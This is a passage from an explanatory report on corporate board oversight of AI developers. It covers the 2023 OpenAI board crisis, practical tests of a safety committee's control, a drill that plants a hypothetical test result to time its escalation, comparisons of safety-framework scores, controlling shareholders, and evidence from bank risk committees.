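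Exemptions can become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose the committee grants four temporary exemptions each quarter and staff close only one. After two years, 24 are still open, and the people who remember why they were temporary may have left. Expiry dates help only if renewing an exemption is harder than letting it lapse. The invented developer allows one renewal, and only if executives have already funded the repair. Any request for a second renewal goes to the full board, with a list of everything that has gone wrong under the exemption since the first vote.

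## Judging whether the board has real control

The hypothetical developer's committee refused to give model C access to the training scheduler. The minutes record the refusal accurately, but they can't show whether the committee would stand by it if the chief executive and the researchers objected and the largest investor called the chair. OpenAI's directors faced that kind of pressure in November 2023, and most of them lost their seats.

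### How OpenAI's board lost control in 2023

OpenAI's board then belonged to a nonprofit that existed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. On Friday, November 17, the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this hindered their work, Fortune (2023) reported. The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Late on Sunday, Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that both men would lead a new AI research team there. By Monday, about 700 employees were threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and only Adam D'Angelo remained from the old board, according to a second report in Fortune (2023).

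The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for anyone else. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave more credible because it suggested they would have jobs to go to. Even Mira Murati, the directors' choice as interim chief executive, disagreed with them. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that she wanted Altman to remain and pressed the board for a fuller justification, although she also accused him of deceiving her at times. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, had helped to remove Altman but soon called for his return. He testified that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

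Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, says the board could not do its job because it did not get the information it needed. She says she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (SRF's Swiss interview *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*). In 2024 she accused Altman of lying to the board, giving it inaccurate information about safety processes and not telling it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund (Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*).

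IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays an account by the journalist Ronan Farrow, who investigated OpenAI for The New Yorker. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. If this account is right, Toner learned more from requesting the original documents than from the chief executive's briefing. Executives may have had a similar problem. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, relays Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board.

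The opposing account comes from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the review found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the decision arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in haste, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman called the events an "incredible betrayal" in court.

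The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner's main complaint was about information, and directors who cannot believe their chief executive cannot rely on anything he tells them about safety. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement about Altman's candour accurately recounted its reasons. The accounts disagree mainly over whether his conduct justified dismissal, and outsiders cannot settle that. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* notes that no written report of the review was released. The two directors OpenAI (2023) put in charge of the review had joined the board as part of the change that brought Altman back. Toner also has an interest in defending her own vote. Much of the later testimony came from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that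 the jury rejected the suit, but it was not asked to decide who was right about the dismissal.

WilmerHale's criticism of the process is worth heeding whichever account is right. Before a board dismisses a chief executive, it needs written evidence, a replacement who supports the decision, and an explanation that staff and investors can read on the first day. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that Sutskever collected evidence for about a year and wrote a 52-page document for the board. Yet Microsoft's chief executive testified that he never got a clear explanation. Secrecy can keep a chief executive from organising against the plan, but only until the directors announce their decision.

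Dismissal is also a drastic way to settle a dispute about one model. An order to hold that model disrupts staff and investors much less, because they can carry on with everything else. A committee that can give such an order, and has done so before, is less likely to need dismissal.

### Five tests of control

Directors can test their own control, and an investor or regulator can ask for the same evidence.

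| Test | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the committee stop a model? | A timed drill in which a real job stops and stays stopped until the committee releases it | A clause in its charter |
| Can it get information without the chief executive? | Original records that a director requested directly, with the dates of request and delivery | Regular briefings by executives |
| Can it hire its own experts? | Work it commissioned and paid for from its own budget | A right to hire with management's consent |
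| Do members keep their seats after a refusal? | Members who blocked something valuable and still served a year later | Praise for their independence |
| Has it changed a decision? | The original proposal, the objection and the different outcome, all dated | A long list of approvals |

The first test costs less than executives may claim. If the invented developer stops model E's training for half an hour, just after saving a checkpoint, 40,000 idle chips at $2 per chip-hour cost $40,000. The drill should include an attempt to restart the run without the committee's permission, because the committee doesn't control the run if any senior engineer can reverse the stop.

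For the second test, a director picks a safety claim from the last board paper and asks the person who holds the original record for it, without going through the chief executive's office. If the record arrives within a day and supports the claim, she has confirmed both the claim and her direct access to the evidence. If staff say they need permission first, she has learned that she can't get evidence without management's approval, which matters more than whether the claim was true.

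The experts in the third test should include a lawyer. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's claim that a company lawyer used an "intimidation" tactic on her during the 2023 dispute. Whatever that lawyer intended, a company's lawyers act for the company and usually take instructions from its executives. Directors in dispute with those executives need a different lawyer, hired in advance, because they may have only a weekend to act.

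Whether committee members keep their seats after a refusal is the hardest test to pass by writing rules. The hypothetical developer gives members fixed three-year terms and requires the full board to publish its reasons for removing one early. These rules make early removal embarrassing but do not prevent it. Stronger rules would also protect members who do the job badly. A committee that has never refused anything important cannot yet know whether its members would keep their seats.

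For the fifth test, suppose the committee considers 24 proposals a year and careful directors would want to change one in ten. The chance that they change none in a year is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, and over two years it is under 1%. Two years of unbroken approval therefore suggests that the directors are not examining the proposals closely. A possible innocent explanation is that executives withdraw or improve weak proposals because they expect a refusal. The committee should keep the drafts so that it can tell which explanation is right.

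### Planting a test result and timing its arrival

A board can also test directly whether bad news reaches it. Suppose in June the head of internal audit adds a false result to model E's test records, in which the model took over a hardened server in 16 of 50 runs. Under the company's rules, that many successes means E has passed its capability threshold. Only the committee chair and one engineer know the result is false. The committee wants the chair to hear of such a result within 24 hours.

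| Person | Target (hours) | Actual (hours) | What the person heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 4 | 3 | 16 of 50 runs; threshold passed |
| Head of the test team | 8 | 6 | The same |
| Head of research | 12 | 10 | Threshold apparently passed |
| Chief risk officer | 16 | 49 | Score higher than last time; retest under way |
| Committee chair | 24 | 53 | Some progress on hacking tasks |

Nobody in this example lied. The head of research wanted to be sure before alarming anyone, so she ordered a retest and waited, and each message was a little vaguer than the last. The chair learned of the result more than a day late and could not have told from the message that E had passed a threshold.

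Shortening the reporting chain fixes this. If the full finding survives each of the four hand-offs 90% of the time, it reaches the chair 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If testers report directly to the chief risk officer, only two hand-offs remain and the figure rises to 81%. The head of research can still order her retest, but she no longer controls when others hear the first result.

The exercise needs a few precautions. The head of audit ends it before staff interrupt customers or notify a regulator, and corrects the test records the same day. Employees know that the company runs such exercises but not when, and nobody may hold back a finding because it might be part of an exercise. Internal audit studies delays so that it can fix the process. If the company punishes the person who caused a delay, staff will put their effort into spotting fake results.

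A few successful exercises are weak evidence that an escalation channel is reliable. A channel that worked only 47% of the time would still pass four out of four exercises about 5% of the time. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the channel works at least 90% of the time, the company would need 29 successes without a failure. Nobody will run that many exercises, so internal audit also compares the dates in the records of real findings, including small ones.

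Public promises of this kind are rare. Stelling and colleagues scored developers' safety frameworks on how they escalate problems. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because it commits to regular safety drills that stress-test its emergency plans.

### What the published frameworks show

That study, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The median score for governance was 20%, and the best was Anthropic's 49%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between that figure and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies know good governance practices from other industries but have not adopted them, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

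Nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for having a board risk committee. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%, and Anthropic scored 25% because its framework involves the board but has no designated committee. On paper, OpenAI's directors could reverse a decision, but its framework scored zero for internal audit, so they had no auditors of their own to tell them when they should.

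These scores measure what companies have put in writing, and their conduct can fall short of it. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. Companies also get credit in the study for describing a process, with no assessment of whether the process is good. According to IBTimes UK, a former OpenAI researcher told The New Yorker that Altman tended to build structures that looked constraining "on paper" and later manoeuvre around them. This is one person's allegation, but no score based on a company's documents could confirm or refute it.

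The scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 49% is for its May 2025 policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Assessors that also consider conduct and research rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came second on governance. It also publishes the quotations behind every score, so a board can repeat the assessment on its own current framework and dispute any judgement it thinks unfair.

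A director might check whether a framework names the bodies that review safety decisions. Google DeepMind's older framework named three councils. The next version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still do the work, but an outsider can no longer ask whether a named body met or what it decided.

### When one shareholder controls the votes

Some companies give founders shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 13% of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder's share of the vote is:

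(13 × 10) ÷ (13 × 10 + 87) ≈ 60%

A founder with 60% of the votes can normally replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk has long held most of the votes.

No committee in a company with a controlling shareholder can be sure of passing the fourth test, even if it passes the others. OpenAI's directors lost to a combination of staff, investors and a popular chief executive in 2023, after five days of public pressure. A controlling shareholder who disagrees with a safety committee can overrule it with just a vote. The directors know this, so the shareholder's power may influence whether they refuse something even if the shareholder never uses it.

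Control by one person can also help safety. A founder who cannot be dismissed can hold back a profitable model despite other shareholders' complaints, which an ordinary chief executive might not dare to do. But the public then depends on the judgement of that founder and of whoever inherits the shares. Gold and Delouya report Altman's testimony about early talks over who would control OpenAI. He said Musk wanted "total control" at first and promised to reduce it later. When the other founders asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk said he might pass the company to his children. This is one side's account, since Altman was Musk's opponent in the lawsuit. Altman doubted the promise because, in his experience with start-ups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company, a concern that applies beyond OpenAI.

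A controlling shareholder who wants a credible safety committee can agree to limit their power to remove its members. At a company like the invented developer, the founder could agree for five years to split their votes on any removal in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. The agreement should state when it ends and who can enforce it. If the founder refuses to sign, that gives the directors evidence of how secure their positions are.

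### Reorganising the staff behind the board

A company can weaken its directors without changing their powers by breaking up or under-resourcing the teams that produce their evidence. In 2026, OpenAI reportedly broke up its preparedness team, which worked on severe risks from its models. Such a reorganisation can be harmless or even useful. Testers who join a product team may see problems earlier, but they may also end up working for a manager who wants to release the model.

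The board can judge such a change by checking what happens to the work. If the invented developer's executives proposed to divide its test team among the research groups, the committee would ask for two lists, one from before the change and one from after. Each would show every test, who runs it, who that person reports to, who can overrule a result and how much computing power the test gets. If a test has no name beside it on the second list, nobody has been assigned to run it. If the person running a test now reports to the head of research, the test has lost some independence, and the chief risk officer should have to agree to that.

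The committee should check the figures again after six months. OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Four employees told The New Yorker that the team received 1% to 2%, Techzine reports, which would be at most a tenth of the promised share. A director could have spotted any such shortfall in a quarterly table of planned and actual use.

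### Evidence from banks

Nobody has yet measured whether better board oversight makes AI developers safer. The closest evidence comes from banks, whose risk functions were severely tested by the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large American bank holding companies. It included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was compared with other executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

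Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability during the financial crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had no clear relation to performance and sometimes had a negative one. This suggests that directors of an AI developer should pay more attention to who can bring them bad news than to how independent they look.

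Both studies are observational, so they cannot prove that the risk officers caused the better results. A cautious bank may hire a powerful risk officer and also make safer loans. Banking also differs from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. Banks lose money often enough for researchers to count the losses, whereas the worst AI accidents may be rare or unprecedented. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on outsiders, so a high share price would be weak evidence of safety. Bank supervisors can also inspect the books and order changes. The risk officers in these studies were backed by that authority, and a risk officer at an AI developer may find it harder to win an argument without it.

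### Self-policing and outside rules

Maciejko and his co-authors, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, call the board the "primary line of defense" because the United States has no federal framework for governing AI. Directors also have practical advantages over a regulator. They can question staff immediately, stop a training run before outsiders know it exists, and adjust a safeguard without waiting for a new law. But directors often know too little about AI, at least at companies in general. The same post cites surveys in which two-thirds of directors said their boards did not know enough about AI and only 23% called themselves fluent in it.

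The opposite view is that no arrangement inside a company can withstand enough commercial pressure. A month after Altman's dismissal and return, Chowdhury argued in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the episode showed companies cannot police themselves. Toner now holds a similar position. In an interview carried in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she described the developers as locked in a race and questioned whether people could trust them to weigh the risks as the public would. But she approved of OpenAI's decision to delay its latest model. She told SRF that she wants companies to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim.

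The sceptics are right that a legal duty applies to a controlling shareholder as well as to the directors, and to competitors at the same time. Employees also cannot repeal a statute by threatening to leave, which is how they were able to reverse the board's decision in 2023. A committee can defend its refusal to release a model much more easily when the law forbids the release than when it relies on its own judgement.

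But a regulator needs good information as much as a board does. Toner sat on OpenAI's board and still learned of a major product from Twitter. An outside official would know even less without the right to inspect records and question staff. Toner also told WBOI that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely, which makes it hard for legislators to prescribe the right tests. If the law enforces each company's own framework, as California's does, companies have a reason to promise little in those frameworks.

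The law is therefore most useful where a board cannot protect itself. Directors can run the drills, request original records and hire a lawyer without new legislation, but they cannot guarantee that they will keep their seats. A legislature could give a safety committee its own budget and a right to company records, and require the company to tell the regulator within five days whenever a member leaves early. The notice would list the member's most recent refusals, and the regulator could interview the member without the company present.
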